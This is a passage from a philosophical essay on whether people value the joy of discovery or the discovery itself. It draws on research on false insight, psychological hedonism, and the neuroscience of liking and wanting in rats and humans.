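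Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, point out that adults are much more accurate about how well they know facts, procedures and stories. This suggests that the students' mistake is mainly about explanations, and that they didn't become more modest simply because they were tested. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, attributes the mistake to features of explanatory understanding that other kinds of knowledge lack. One proposal is that people mistake what they could work out with the device in front of them for what they already know. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists make the same mistake about their own theories.

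These experiments measured how well people thought they understood something, not the joy of discovery. The psychologist Ruben Laukkonen and his colleagues have studied something closer to that joy, the "Aha!" moment, in which an answer arrives suddenly with pleasure and a feeling of certainty. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) gave 300 people statements in which one word was an anagram. There were 26 statements, half of them false, and participants had 20 seconds to solve each anagram (Warren, 2019, *Eureka moments have a "dark side"*). One statement was that the Cocos Islands are part of "idnionsea", an anagram of Indonesia, but the islands belong to Australia. People solved about 60% of the anagrams, and they rated a statement as more likely to be true when they had solved its anagram, whether or not it was true. The effect was larger when they also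 had an Aha moment, which happened on 39% of trials.

The participants did discover which word the letters spelled, but they mistakenly treated the feeling that came with this small discovery as evidence about the islands.

In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) tried the same thing with claims that are hard to check, such as "Free will is a powerful oinliusl". Participants rated each completed claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), giving an average of 7.21 when they had an Aha moment and 6.35 when they didn't. In a second sample, the averages were 7.34 and 6.52. The difference remained when the researchers looked only at anagrams that people had solved, so any tendency for solving a puzzle to make a claim easier to take in, and so more believable, can't fully explain it. In a later experiment, some participants solved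 the anagram and then waited ten seconds before they saw the claim. For them, an Aha moment made almost no difference, with averages of 6.20 with one and 6.02 without.

The effect is less than one point on a 12-point scale, so these moments shifted opinions only slightly. The researchers also couldn't control who had an Aha moment. Participants reported theirs after rating the claim, so a person who already agreed that free will is an illusion might have been readier to report one. The researchers looked for signs of this but found that people reported about as many Aha moments with the least believable claims as with the most believable ones.

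William James had a much stronger false feeling of discovery when he inhaled nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. In a note to *On Some Hegelisms* (1882), he describes an intensely exciting sense of metaphysical illumination. He filled pages with his insights, including "What's mistake but a kind of take?", and admits that they seem like drivel to a sober reader. Twenty years later he still thought the experience might have some metaphysical significance, although his notes didn't contain any discovery.

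James's gas is probably the closest real equivalent to Stock's pill. One important difference is that the feeling wore off, and James could then read what he had written. Other people never get this check, or don't trust it when they do. The mathematician John Nash, whom Laukkonen and colleagues quote, was asked why he had believed aliens were recruiting him to save the world. He answered that his ideas about supernatural beings had come to him in the same way as his mathematical ideas, so he took them seriously.

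### How often insights are right

Nash had good reason to trust the feeling, because it had served him extremely well in mathematics, and it serves other people well too, at least on puzzles. Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, ran four experiments with word puzzles and visual puzzles. According to Scientific American, college students reported after each puzzle whether they had worked the answer out step by step or it had sprung to mind. In all four experiments, the answers that sprang to mind were more often correct. Big Think's *‘A-ha!’ Moments vs. Analysis* gives the rates of correct answers as 93.7% for insight and 78.3% for analysis.

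Ellis, Robison and Brewer (2021), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, found the same pattern in 459 students. Some of their puzzles gave three words, such as "cream", "skate" and "water", and asked for a fourth that goes with all of them (here, "ice"). Random guesses would almost never be right, so insights on these puzzles are correct far more often than chance, and they are also correct more often than answers reached by deliberate work. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* found a correlation of 0.40 between how strongly people felt an insight and how accurate they were on classic insight puzzles, and 0.24 on puzzles that people usually solve in steps (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

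Drexel University's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right* quotes Salvi's suspicion that insights might owe their reputation to selective reporting, because people tell stories about the ones that worked and forget the others. Her experiments avoided this problem by counting both correct and incorrect insights. Part of the accuracy gap may still come from the time limit. When time runs out, someone halfway through testing possibilities can enter a guess, which counts as an analytic answer, while someone waiting for an insight has nothing to enter.

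False insights also tend to feel weaker. *What about False Insights?* found that people felt more pleasure and certainty when their sudden solutions were correct. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* reports a similar difference for false insights that the experimenters induced by getting people to think about a topic and then showing them anagrams that looked like words related to it. So in ordinary life the strength of the joy is some evidence that the discovery is real, though it would be no evidence for someone who had taken the pill.

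People can usually check the answer to a puzzle at once, but they can't do that with much of what they want to understand. In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the diaries of 45 physicists and 53 professional writers, who recorded their most creative idea every evening for two weeks, noted whether it had come with an Aha, and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. Six months later they rated the same ideas again. The writers' ratings of their Aha ideas fell from 5.07 to 4.59, while the physicists' rose from 3.98 to 4.45. Ratings of ideas without an Aha rose in both groups. These results are only suggestive, because people were rating the creativity of their own ideas and the two groups differed in age and much else. But they fit the explanation McGuinness and colleagues favour, that a feeling of insight is most reliable when the person already knows enough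 to recognise a right answer.

### Explanation, orgasm and clarity

In *Explanation as Orgasm* (1998), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that explanation is to theory-making roughly what orgasm is to reproduction. In her account, human beings, and young children above all, have a system for working out what causes what. Unpleasant puzzlement and the satisfaction of an "aha" push them to use it. The system's function is to produce accurate theories, and the satisfaction is the reward for using it. But people can have the satisfaction without a true theory, just as they can have sex without having children.

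Gopnik's comparison supports the origin claim at most, not the object claim. It may look like the best argument yet for the pill, because people who use contraception get the pleasure without the reproduction, most of them aren't making a mistake by their own standards, and a scientist could apparently do the same with explanation. But if Gopnik is right, evolution favoured sex because it led to reproduction, and not every lover has wanted that. Lovers want many things, including each other, and some couples do want a child and would be very unhappy with an orgasm instead. So we can't tell from either the function of the scientist's curiosity or its reward whether she wants the theory.

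In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), J. D. Trout argues that scientists and everyone else treat the feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is good, although the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. He attributes it partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that one could have predicted it. Many systems in the history of science gave their followers a strong sense of understanding but were false. Trout concludes that the feeling is a useful guide only if the explanations that produce it are accurate. Henk de Regt objected that understanding a theory is a skill, such as being able to see what the theory implies without a full calculation, and that Trout's criticisms apply only to the feeling. The pill produces the feeling without the skill,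 so it doesn't provide understanding in de Regt's sense.

C. Thi Nguyen's *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) argues that because nobody has time to investigate everything, we treat the feeling that a matter is clear as a sign that we have investigated it enough. This makes us easy to exploit. Someone can design a conspiracy theory so that every event fits a category and every question has a quick answer. He can make it clearer than the truth because he doesn't have to get anything right. His followers then stop asking questions before they find the flaws.

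On Nguyen's account, the pill would produce no discoveries and would also remove the reason to look for them, because a scientist who took it would believe that she already had her answer. Giving up the search would be a loss to her only if she wanted the answer itself and not just the feeling of having found it.

### The world and the world as someone sees it

Two commenters on *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* worked out a notation that makes this distinction easier to discuss. Let W be a way the world might be, including everything that nobody is aware of.

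- F(W) is how good W is by a particular person's standards.
- O(W) is W as she perceives it, which may leave things out or get them wrong.
- H(O(W)) is how happy she is, which depends on how things seem to her.

One reader at first saw no difference between "this makes me happier" and "I value this more". Another commenter asked him to consider two worlds. In W₁, someone important to him dies. In W₂, the person lives, but a change to his brain makes it seem to him that they have died. Everything seems the same to him in both worlds, so O(W₁) = O(W₂), and he is equally miserable. But if he cares whether the person lives, F(W₂) is greater than F(W₁).

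After some discussion he gave up his original claim and adopted a weaker one, that happiness is a person's perception of how well the world meets her standards. In symbols:

H(O(W)) = F(O(W))

Suppose this is true of our scientist, so that her happiness is always exactly as great as it should be if the world is as it seems to her. Even then, we can conclude that her happiness equals F(W) only if O(W) matches W in every respect she cares about. Let D be a world in which she makes a discovery, and P a world in which the pill convinces her that she has made the same discovery. Then O(D) = O(P), so F(O(D)) = F(O(P)) and she is equally happy in both. But if she values actual discovery, F(D) is greater than F(P), and she knows which world is which when she decides whether to take the pill.

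The feeling of having discovered something is like a fuel gauge. It may be accurate as long as nobody tampers with it, but pushing the needle doesn't fill the tank. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wonders why people argue against wireheading at all, since it is supposed to "max out our utility function". The electrode maximises pleasant feelings, which would maximise the utility function only of someone who valued nothing else.

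Happiness also probably doesn't always equal F(O(W)). The reader on the other side of the discussion said that he had sometimes changed his mind about whether a thing made the world better but was still just as happy to see it, so his F had changed without changing his H. Similarly, a chemist who hears that her rival's vaccine works may sincerely think that the world is better for it and still feel miserable.

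A hedonist who cares only about his own happiness can say that for him F(W) is H(O(W)). This is a coherent thing to value, but he then can't accept the claim that happiness is the perception of how well the world meets one's standards. If his only standard is how happy he is, that claim leads to an endless regress, like the one with the hot bath. He needs another account of happiness, such as the phenomenalist's.

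### Whether the joy, the discovery or both are valuable

Suppose a discovery is of no use to anyone, so that we can ignore cures and inventions. Heathwood's article on hedonism in *The International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2013) separates what makes a life better for the person living it from what makes the world better. Much of the argument about the pill confuses the two. Yudkowsky seems to have the world in mind when he talks about where he is trying to steer the future. A critic in the comments, whom the others address as Toby, is talking about the person's own life. Toby says someone could coherently fight to avoid the pill and yet have a better life if somebody slipped it into her drink.

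The best argument for joy alone is based on an imagined woman who knows the age of the universe and is completely unmoved by it. Heathwood says it can seem implausible that this knowledge makes her better off. The underlying idea is that nothing can be good for a person unless it engages her in some way. Toby adds that people who disagree have probably failed to imagine her without a little satisfaction.

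This is a strong argument against the view that discovery is valuable whether or not anyone enjoys it and that joy adds nothing, but it doesn't show that joy is enough. If a good has to engage a person, an enjoyed discovery meets that requirement just as the pill does. To show that only the joy matters, the hedonist needs a further principle, such as that nothing can affect how well someone's life goes unless it affects her experience. Toby accepts this principle, but anyone who thinks the pill would deprive her of something valuable will reject it.

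Yudkowsky requires both joy and discovery for full value, but he doesn't say how much is left when one of them is missing. Each might be worth something separately, so that the pill gives a person part of what she would have had. Or the value might lie in the combination, so that joy without discovery is worth nothing. Enjoyed discovery may be what G. E. Moore called an organic unity, a whole whose value differs from the total value of its parts. The screensaver in the closed room doesn't settle which of these Yudkowsky means, because nobody is in the room. The depressed scientist does know her answer, and some people will think that this is worth something to her even if she doesn't enjoy it.

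Fred Feldman has an intermediate view. In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), he develops several versions of hedonism on which the value of a pleasure depends on more than how strong it is and how long it lasts. On the truth-adjusted version, it also depends on whether what the person is pleased about is true. We can write the value of a pleasure as

intensity × duration × t

where t is 1 if the object of the pleasure is true and some smaller number if it is false. The scientist on the pill is pleased that she has made a discovery. She hasn't, so her pleasure counts for less than the same pleasure in a colleague who has.

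The four accounts give different verdicts on the cells of the earlier table:

| Account | Discovery and joy | Discovery, no joy | Joy, no discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy alone | Full value | None | Full value |
| Discovery alone | Full value | Full value | None |
| Both required (Yudkowsky) | Full value | Less, perhaps none | Less, perhaps none |
| Truth-adjusted hedonism (Feldman) | Full value | None | Reduced |

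Feldman's version handles cases like Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman, who dies happy, falsely believing that his family loves him and that his company is thriving. Heathwood suggests another explanation of what is wrong with the businessman's life: he failed to achieve his aims. It's an open question whether this kind of failure makes someone worse off. The same could be said of a scientist who took the pill after years of looking for a real answer.

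The adjustment also doesn't always pick out discoveries, because a belief can be true without being knowledge. Suppose the pill makes a mathematician delighted that a certain conjecture is true, and by luck it is. Her pleasure has a true object and keeps its full value, although she has discovered nothing. If she is instead pleased that she has proved the conjecture, the object is false and the pleasure loses value. And if she is pleased only that she feels wonderful, the object is true, so the pleasure again keeps its full value. If an electrode produced only this last kind of pleasure, the adjustment would not reduce the pleasure's value.

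Heathwood notes that philosophers doubt whether these theories are still hedonism. The truth-adjusted version resembles hedonism in holding that only pleasure is good, but it also implies that two pleasures that feel exactly alike can differ in value because of a fact about the planets. Anyone who accepts this has given up the claim that only the brain state matters.

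## Whether brain reward is the one thing desired

The philosopher Carolyn Morillo thought that only pleasure matters, and that pleasure is an event in the brain's reward system. In papers from the early 1990s and in her book *Contingent Creatures* (1995), she argued that people want this "reward event" for its own sake and want everything else because it sets the event off.

Morillo's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) presents it, starts from the fact that desires explain actions. If wanting a mango were only a disposition to go and get one, saying that Janet went to the shop because she wanted a mango would explain very little. So Morillo thinks that a desire must be something distinct from the action. She argues that what causes actions in the brain is the reward system's release of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, together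 with the person's beliefs about how to get things. She also thinks that this release is what pleasure is. Episodes of pleasure therefore cause actions in the way that desires do, and she concludes that desires are episodes of pleasure.

So far this is a version of the realisation claim, because it is about what desiring consists in. To reach the object claim, Morillo also needs her view that pleasure is intrinsic and isn't about anything else. If she is right, the event that moves the astronomer isn't about the universe, and cosmology just happens to trigger it in her. Stamps might trigger the same event in her brother, and on this view both of them want that event, even though they seem to want different things.

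Morillo's theory is easier to test than most forms of hedonism. If pleasure is the release of dopamine, an animal with almost no dopamine should feel almost no pleasure, and an animal with extra dopamine should enjoy things more as well as work harder for them.

### Rats and patients who stimulated their own brains

James Olds and Peter Milner's experiments on rats seem at first to strongly support Morillo. In 1954 they reported putting electrodes into rats' brains, many of them in the septal area, and giving each rat a lever that sent a brief current through its own electrode. One rat pressed the lever more than 7,500 times in twelve hours. When the experimenters switched the current off, the rats soon stopped pressing. In later experiments, rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, and some starved because they pressed it during the only time they had for eating.

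The current was clearly a powerful reinforcer, meaning that the rats did more of whatever had brought it on. Olds and Milner claimed only this "positive reinforcement" in their title. But Olds later wrote a popular article called "Pleasure Centers in the Brain", and many people came to think that the rats were in bliss. We can't tell whether they were by counting presses, because a rat would press again if it enjoyed each pulse, but also if it enjoyed nothing and each pulse only made it want another.

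The experiments are also weak evidence about what rats normally want. Before the operation, these rats looked for food, water and other rats. The current may have given them a new desire that overwhelmed the old ones, as heroin sometimes does to people. Their wanting the current doesn't show that they had wanted its effect on the brain whenever they looked for food.

Human patients can at least say how the stimulation feels. From the 1950s the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients in New Orleans and gave some of them buttons to stimulate themselves. One man, known as B-19, pressed his button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when it ended. Heath described him as euphoric and reported that the man felt pleasure, alertness and warmth. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach later reviewed this work and a similar case from 1986. They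 saw little sign that the patients enjoyed the stimulation, but a clear urge to press the button again.

This evidence is hard to weigh because Heath had few patients, they were ill, and he was stimulating B-19's brain as part of an attempt to change the man's sexual orientation. Some of his other patients carried their buttons on their belts. Heath told an interviewer that when they felt good they didn't stimulate themselves constantly, as Olds's rats did, and that the current had a big effect only when they were depressed. If he was right, patients who felt well could have a reward event whenever they liked but mostly did other things. That would be surprising if the reward event were all they wanted, though perhaps the current triggered only a weak one.

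A hedonist can accept that the patients felt an urge and little enjoyment, and say that the nagging urge was unpleasant and they pressed the button to relieve it. Hedonists think people want to avoid pain as well as get pleasure, so on this account the patients are not a counterexample to hedonism. But this reply doesn't help Morillo, because on her theory the stimulated event should itself have been pleasant.

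### How to measure liking and wanting

Testing Morillo's theory properly requires separate measures of how much an animal enjoys something and how hard it will work to get it. Luke Muehlhauser's *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011), an essay for the forum LessWrong, explains how neuroscientists measure the two.

Researchers measure enjoyment by watching the animal's face. Rats and human babies both lick their lips rhythmically when they taste sugar water, and both gape when they taste something bitter. In a typical experiment, the researcher squirts a solution into the rat's mouth through a thin tube, films its face and counts the reactions. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get the taste, so a rat that has lost all motivation can still show whether it likes sugar.

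These reactions follow human pleasure quite closely. Food is more pleasant when we are hungry, and hungry rats lick their lips more at sweet tastes than full ones do. Water saltier than the sea disgusts people and makes rats gape. But when people's bodies are short of salt, they say it tastes good, and salt-starved rats lick their lips at it.

Researchers measure wanting by an animal's effort. They record how fast a rat runs towards food, how often it presses a lever, and whether it stops to sniff at something on the way.

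Berridge, who developed much of this work, writes "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks because he means brain processes that may be unconscious. "Wanting" in his sense is a pull towards a reward or a cue for it, such as the smell of coffee, and need not involve any thought about the future. The astronomer's wish to know the age of the universe is a more reflective desire, which may or may not come with such a pull. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge count learning as a further component of reward, so the word "reward" can refer to "liking", "wanting" or learning.

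Lip-licking is only indirect evidence of pleasure. Newborn babies who lack most of their forebrain make the usual faces at sweet and bitter tastes, and so do rats after surgeons have disconnected the forebrain from the rest of the brain. If these babies and rats feel nothing, a facial reaction alone can't prove pleasure. The measure is still useful in animals with intact brains, because their reactions rise and fall under the same conditions as reported pleasure does in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure also cautions that most research on liking comes from invasive experiments on rodents.

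None of these animals was enjoying a discovery, either. But Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, report that brain scans of people show surprisingly similar circuitry at work in very different pleasures. This gives us some reason to think that the findings about sugar also apply to the joy of discovery.

### Changing one without the other

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, tested whether pleasure needs dopamine. They used a poison that kills dopamine neurons, and some of their rats lost up to 99% of the dopamine in the brain regions most important for reward. Rats in this condition don't feed themselves and will starve even when food is available. Yet when these rats had sugar in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as healthy rats did, and they gaped normally at bitter quinine. They could also learn to dislike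 a taste paired with illness.

Studies of people give similar evidence. Muehlhauser cites one in which patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, found chocolate milk as pleasant as anyone else did. He also cites experiments in which volunteers took amphetamine or cocaine together with a drug that blocks dopamine. The volunteers still enjoyed the high but wanted the amphetamine or cocaine less.

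Other experiments raise dopamine instead. In 2003 Susana Peciña and her colleagues, including Berridge, studied mice with a mutation that left about 70% more dopamine than usual between their neurons. When the mice ran down an alley to a sweet reward, the mutants left the start box sooner than ordinary mice, paused less often, were harder to distract and took a more direct route. But they didn't lick their lips any more than ordinary mice when they tasted sugar. In people, too, the size of a drug-induced rise in dopamine correlates with how much they say they want more of the drug, not with how much they say they like it.

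Both results count against Morillo's view. It requires a single event that is pleasant and also drives action, but these seem to be different events. Dopamine seems to drive effort, while Berridge attributes pleasure to small "hotspots" elsewhere in the brain's reward circuits, where the brain's own opioids and cannabis-like chemicals act. Morillo could locate the reward event in the hotspots and still hold that pleasure is a brain event. But that event would no longer be the one that sends the mouse down the alley, and she called the reward event a desire because it causes action.

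The evidence that originally supported her view has another explanation. The reward system is active when people feel pleasure, and stimulating it with drugs or electrodes can cause pleasure. But as the encyclopedia's entry on desire points out, we would expect the same if the reward system were one of the normal causes of pleasure rather than pleasure itself.

### Rats that wanted salt before they had liked it

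In 2009, Amy Tindell, Berridge and their colleagues taught rats that one signal meant sugar was coming and another meant a squirt of extremely salty water, which the rats had always found disgusting. The researchers recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region deep in the brain where firing reflects both liking and wanting. These neurons fired vigorously at the signal for sugar and much less at the signal for salt.

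The researchers then used drugs to drain the rats' bodies of salt, which had never happened to them before. When the rats were next given the salt signal, without any salt, the neurons fired strongly in response. The rats hadn't yet tasted salt while short of it, so they had no memory of ever enjoying it. Muehlhauser concludes that mammals can come to want something they have never enjoyed.

The kind of hedonism on which a rat wants a thing only because it remembers the thing as pleasant can't easily explain this, because these rats remembered the salt as horrible. A hedonist can say instead that a salt-starved rat finds the idea of salt pleasant, or that its brain works out afresh how good salt would now taste. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because nobody can measure how much pleasure a rat expects. The researchers also inferred wanting from the firing of neurons and not from effort,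 though in a later experiment salt-starved rats did run to a lever that had previously signalled salt and that they had avoided.

### What the separation of liking and wanting proves

Muehlhauser wrote his essay for people who tell him that all human action aims at pleasure. He first asks whether they would let scientists connect them for life to a machine that gave them the greatest possible pleasure and then launch them into deep space, where nobody could interfere. Most say no. Since people can be wrong about what they want, he then turns to neuroscience, which he thinks confirms that "we desire more than pleasure."

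This doesn't follow from the experiments alone. The mutant mice worked harder for sugar without liking it more, but they may still have been working for the pleasure of the taste, only harder than that pleasure warranted. Similarly, a man who queues all night for a mediocre restaurant is overestimating the meal or getting carried away, but he could still be there for the enjoyment. To refute the object claim, we need someone who wants a thing for its own sake and expects neither pleasure nor relief from it.

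Addicts seem the most likely examples of people who want something without expecting pleasure from it. Garson's *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (2016) discusses patients with Parkinson's disease who compulsively take more and more L-DOPA, a medicine that the brain turns into dopamine. They don't greatly enjoy it, and some of them may know this. Garson thinks that such patients are at least a problem for the object claim. But when he asked Berridge whether anyone had documented a person who strongly wanted something and believed it would bring no pleasure, there didn't seem to be a clear case. Researchers have partly separated wanting from liking in people, but they haven't shown that wanting can be completely separated from expected pleasure, which is what the hedonist's opponents need.

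The philosopher Timothy Schroeder also thinks the experiments don't refute hedonism on their own. In *Psychological Hedonism Refuted by Philosophy and Neuroscience, Working Together*, he argues that Berridge's own arguments against hedonism fail, but that the neuroscience does refute it when combined with some philosophical principles.

Peter Carruthers, another philosopher who works closely with the science, argues that pleasure is part of desire. *Pleasure and Desire* summarises the account in his 2025 book, *Explaining our Actions*. On this account, when someone considers an option, her brain represents the outcome, and networks that assess value respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of the representation. To desire something is to represent it as pleasant. When the astronomer thinks of knowing the age of the universe, her brain responds with pleasure,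 and so she wants to know it.

Carruthers thinks that pleasure carries information about how good something is for the organism, much as the look of a ripe tomato carries information about the tomato. An astronomer drawn to a prospect that looks good to her wants the prospect itself, just as someone who picks a tomato because it looks red wants the tomato. His view is therefore not hedonism, even though he says that a desire in effect represents a pleasant future event. Pleasure can also be wrong about how good something is, and on this account an electrode that produced pleasure directly would give the astronomer's brain false information. Carruthers agrees with Morillo that conscious pleasure has a feel of its own, but disagrees with her by holding that it also carries information about value.

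Scientists and philosophers haven't settled how liking and wanting are related. Some neuroscientists still prefer to explain both with a single set of rewards, which motivate an animal while it pursues them and produce emotion when it gets them or misses out. But several scientists who once held something like the narrower claim that dopamine is pleasure have given it up.

### Stimulating wanting and learning as well

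People who refuse the pleasure machine say they also want to travel and help their friends. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay finds it more plausible that, besides pleasure, they just want "a dopamine hit." A proper wirehead would then need a better machine that stimulated wanting, and perhaps learning, as well as liking.

This is a good objection to one step in Muehlhauser's case. If a machine leaves out part of what happens in the brain when people get what they want, someone may refuse it because of the missing part, so her refusal doesn't show that she wants anything outside her head. She couldn't refuse the better machine for that reason. It would also imitate research better, since a scientist on it would feel eager and absorbed as well as pleased.

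But anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that pleasure is the only thing people want, and has nothing very plausible to replace it with. Stimulating someone's wanting makes her want things without giving her what she wants. A thirsty hiker doesn't become less thirsty when we make her crave the stream more. If the machine made the astronomer want to know the age of the universe more than ever, she might well unplug herself and go back to the telescope. The designers could prevent this by making her want only the machine, but that would replace her desire rather than satisfy it. Similarly, they could strengthen connections between her neurons just as learning a new fact would, but she would have learned nothing about the universe unless what she came to believe was true.

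The reply fits the realisation claim, since an advanced enough machine could presumably produce every part of the astronomer's caring about the universe. But the commenter only assumes that she wants those parts for their own sake.

Muehlhauser quotes researchers who found single neurons in the ventral pallidum that carry signals for liking, wanting and learning at different moments. He suggests that this may be why we so easily confuse wanting with liking. Because the neurons are shared, it would also be hard for an electrode to stimulate just one of these signals.

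### Liking as the feeling of reinforcement

In *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* (2011), the blogger Scott Alexander proposes an explanation for why a brain would have both liking and wanting. He suggests that liking is how positive reinforcement feels, and wanting is how the motivation to do something feels, from the inside. He warns that formal research doesn't take this view and treats the two as separate systems with different evolutionary histories.

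Alexander proposes that liking and wanting usually go together because we become motivated to repeat whatever has been reinforced. He thinks they can diverge because reinforcement affects behaviour in peculiar ways. It depends on context, so a person who has enjoyed popcorn at the cinema may crave it there but never think of it at a used car dealership. Occasional reinforcement can be especially powerful. Alexander describes a beginner at golf who plays badly on nearly every hole but sometimes hits par and thinks he has finally learned how to play. He keeps playing without enjoying it much. People also give too much weight to the next few seconds, so someone may keep reading a joke book even though he knows he would prefer the novel on the shelf, which takes a few pages to become engaging.

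Research is a lot like the golfer's game. An experimenter whose apparatus fails nine days out of ten may be miserable for most of the year and still be unable to stay away from the laboratory. A psychologist who studies reinforcement would expect this, because the successes are rare and unpredictable. But the experimenter may also want to know the result of the experiment, and the pattern of rewards doesn't rule that out.

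If Alexander is right, the joy of discovery is what it feels like when the brain strengthens whatever led to the discovery. The joy would then be a sign that the brain is learning what to do next time, and we would have no particular reason to expect it to be the goal. In the dopamine experiments, liking survived without dopamine, which might count against Alexander if dopamine drives reinforcement, as many scientists think. Others disagree, and Berridge and Robinson concluded from their experiments on rats that reward learning doesn't depend on dopamine.

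Alexander himself draws a more unsettling conclusion, that the language of preference isn't very useful in cases like these. If a man wants popcorn in a cinema but not in another building, we may learn little by asking how much he "really" wants it. This is a problem both for the hedonist, who says there is one thing people really want, and for anyone who says the astronomer really wants knowledge. Still, a desire that comes and goes is for something while it lasts, and in the cinema the man's desire is for popcorn.

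### What makes something a reward

Schroeder agrees with Morillo that we should find out what desire is by looking for what causes its familiar effects in the brain, and that this is the dopamine-releasing reward system. But he thinks the system's activity causes pleasure rather than being pleasure itself. It also drives an unconscious kind of learning that strengthens whatever the brain has just been doing. According to the encyclopedia, his theory is that to want something is to have a brain in which representing that thing sets off this kind of learning.

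Suppose the astronomer finds out how old the universe is. Her brain represents that she now knows, her reward system responds, and the response strengthens the habits of thought and action that led to the discovery. Her brain is treating knowledge of the universe's age as a reward, and according to Schroeder, that is what wanting the knowledge consists of. The dopamine is part of how her brain treats the knowledge as a reward.

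Morillo and Schroeder could agree about which neurons fire in the astronomer's brain and still disagree about what she wants. Morillo would say that she wants the neurons to fire. Schroeder would say that the firing makes something else count as a reward, and that what she wants depends on which representations trigger it. On his theory, a person could want dopamine for its own sake, but only if her brain represented dopamine and used that representation to drive learning, and most people who have enjoyed finding something out had never heard of dopamine.

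Schroeder also has a natural explanation of why Olds and Milner's rats kept pressing the lever. The current may have produced the learning signal, or something like it, when nothing the rat wanted had happened. The signal would then have strengthened the rat's tendency to repeat what it had just done, which was press the lever. This explanation doesn't require all the rat's earlier desires to have been for the signal.

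But Schroeder's theory has the odd consequence that a creature that couldn't move or feel anything could have desires, provided it could represent things and learn in the right way. Most people would say that such a creature doesn't want anything. His account of pleasure is also disputed. He thinks pleasure is a way of sensing that one's desires are, on the whole, better satisfied than before, but according to the encyclopedia's entry on pleasure, the support for this in neuroscience is very slim. We can reject both views and still accept his point against Morillo that a system can be involved in every desire without being the object of any of them.

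### Pleasure as the goal and pleasure as what keeps a desire going

Garson thinks that Bentham's remark about pain and pleasure as our sovereign masters is ambiguous. It could describe either of two theories.

Inferential hedonism is the object claim plus the view that people want things other than pleasure because they believe these things will bring them pleasure or be part of it.

Reinforcement hedonists say that a person's ultimate desires, whatever they are for, last only because of their connection with pleasure, and that she needn't believe anything about this connection. She may enjoy getting what she wants, or only imagining it, as a monk who never has sex may want it all his life because he enjoys the thought of it. This theory is close to the origin claim, but it covers why a desire lasts as well as where it came from. On this theory, the astronomer's curiosity would fade if it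 stopped giving her any pleasure, but until then she could still want to know the age of the universe for its own sake.

Garson supports the second theory with work by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. In one experiment, experimenters made a rat sick a few hours after it drank sugar water. Its body now associated the taste with nausea, but the rat didn't know this and went looking for sugar water again. As soon as it tasted some, it felt ill and quickly lost interest. Dickinson thinks that animals have one system that sets goals and another, older one that responds automatically to what the body needs. Pleasure and displeasure connect the two, so that an animal doesn't keep pursuing things that harm it. On this account, the rat wants sugar water throughout, and the nausea changes how strong that desire is.

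The philosopher Chandra Sripada pointed out that an inferential hedonist could explain this experiment too. Perhaps the rat wanted pleasure, believed that sugar water would provide it, and then changed its mind. Garson accepts this, so he rejects inferential hedonism for a different reason, which he takes from Sober and David Sloan Wilson. They compare two ways in which evolution could have made parents look after their children. Parents could want their children to do well, or they could want only pleasure, enjoy looking after children, and believe that they will enjoy it. The two designs would use about the same energy, and both were probably available. But the second depends on an extra belief that can go wrong, since a parent who stops expecting any pleasure stops caring for the child. Sober and Wilson infer that evolution is more likely to have produced the first.

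Stephen Stich replies that the extra belief might be so deeply embedded that no evidence could change it, making the second kind of parent just as reliable. Garson answers that a mutation could still prevent the belief from forming, which leaves a small difference that can matter over many generations.

We could make a similar argument about curiosity. An animal that wants to know what is behind the bushes will go and look, whereas one that wants only the pleasure of finding out will look if it also believes that finding out will be pleasant, and may stay where it is after a run of disappointments. I wouldn't put much weight on this argument, because evolution doesn't always produce the most reliable design, and frightened or exhausted animals are sometimes better off not looking. But it shows that pleasure in discovery can be useful without being what an animal wants.

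Reinforcement hedonism, the view that pleasure alone keeps ultimate desires going, may itself be too strong. Garson says it would count against the view if dopamine turned out to cause pleasure and strengthen desires by separate routes, because then the pleasure wouldn't be what strengthened them. He doesn't think the evidence settles this. But the mutant mice wanted sugar more without liking it more, and Tindell's salt-starved rats responded to the salt signal before they had tasted anything good, with no new experience of salt. Dickinson's rat, by contrast, had to feel sick before it lost interest in sugar water. So pleasure is probably one of several things that shape what animals want.

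The brain evidence therefore supports a modest origin claim, that pleasure helps determine which desires people form and keep. It counts heavily against Morillo's version of the object claim, since dopamine release doesn't seem to be pleasure. These experiments neither refute nor support a hedonist who says only that people always want the pleasure they expect. A counterexample to that view would be a patient who pursued something for its own sake and sincerely expected neither pleasure nor relief from it, but nobody seems to have documented one clearly.

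## What curiosity seeks

Curious people may provide the missing counterexample to hedonism. Experimenters can offer them answers that are useless or likely to upset them, and see whether they still want to know.

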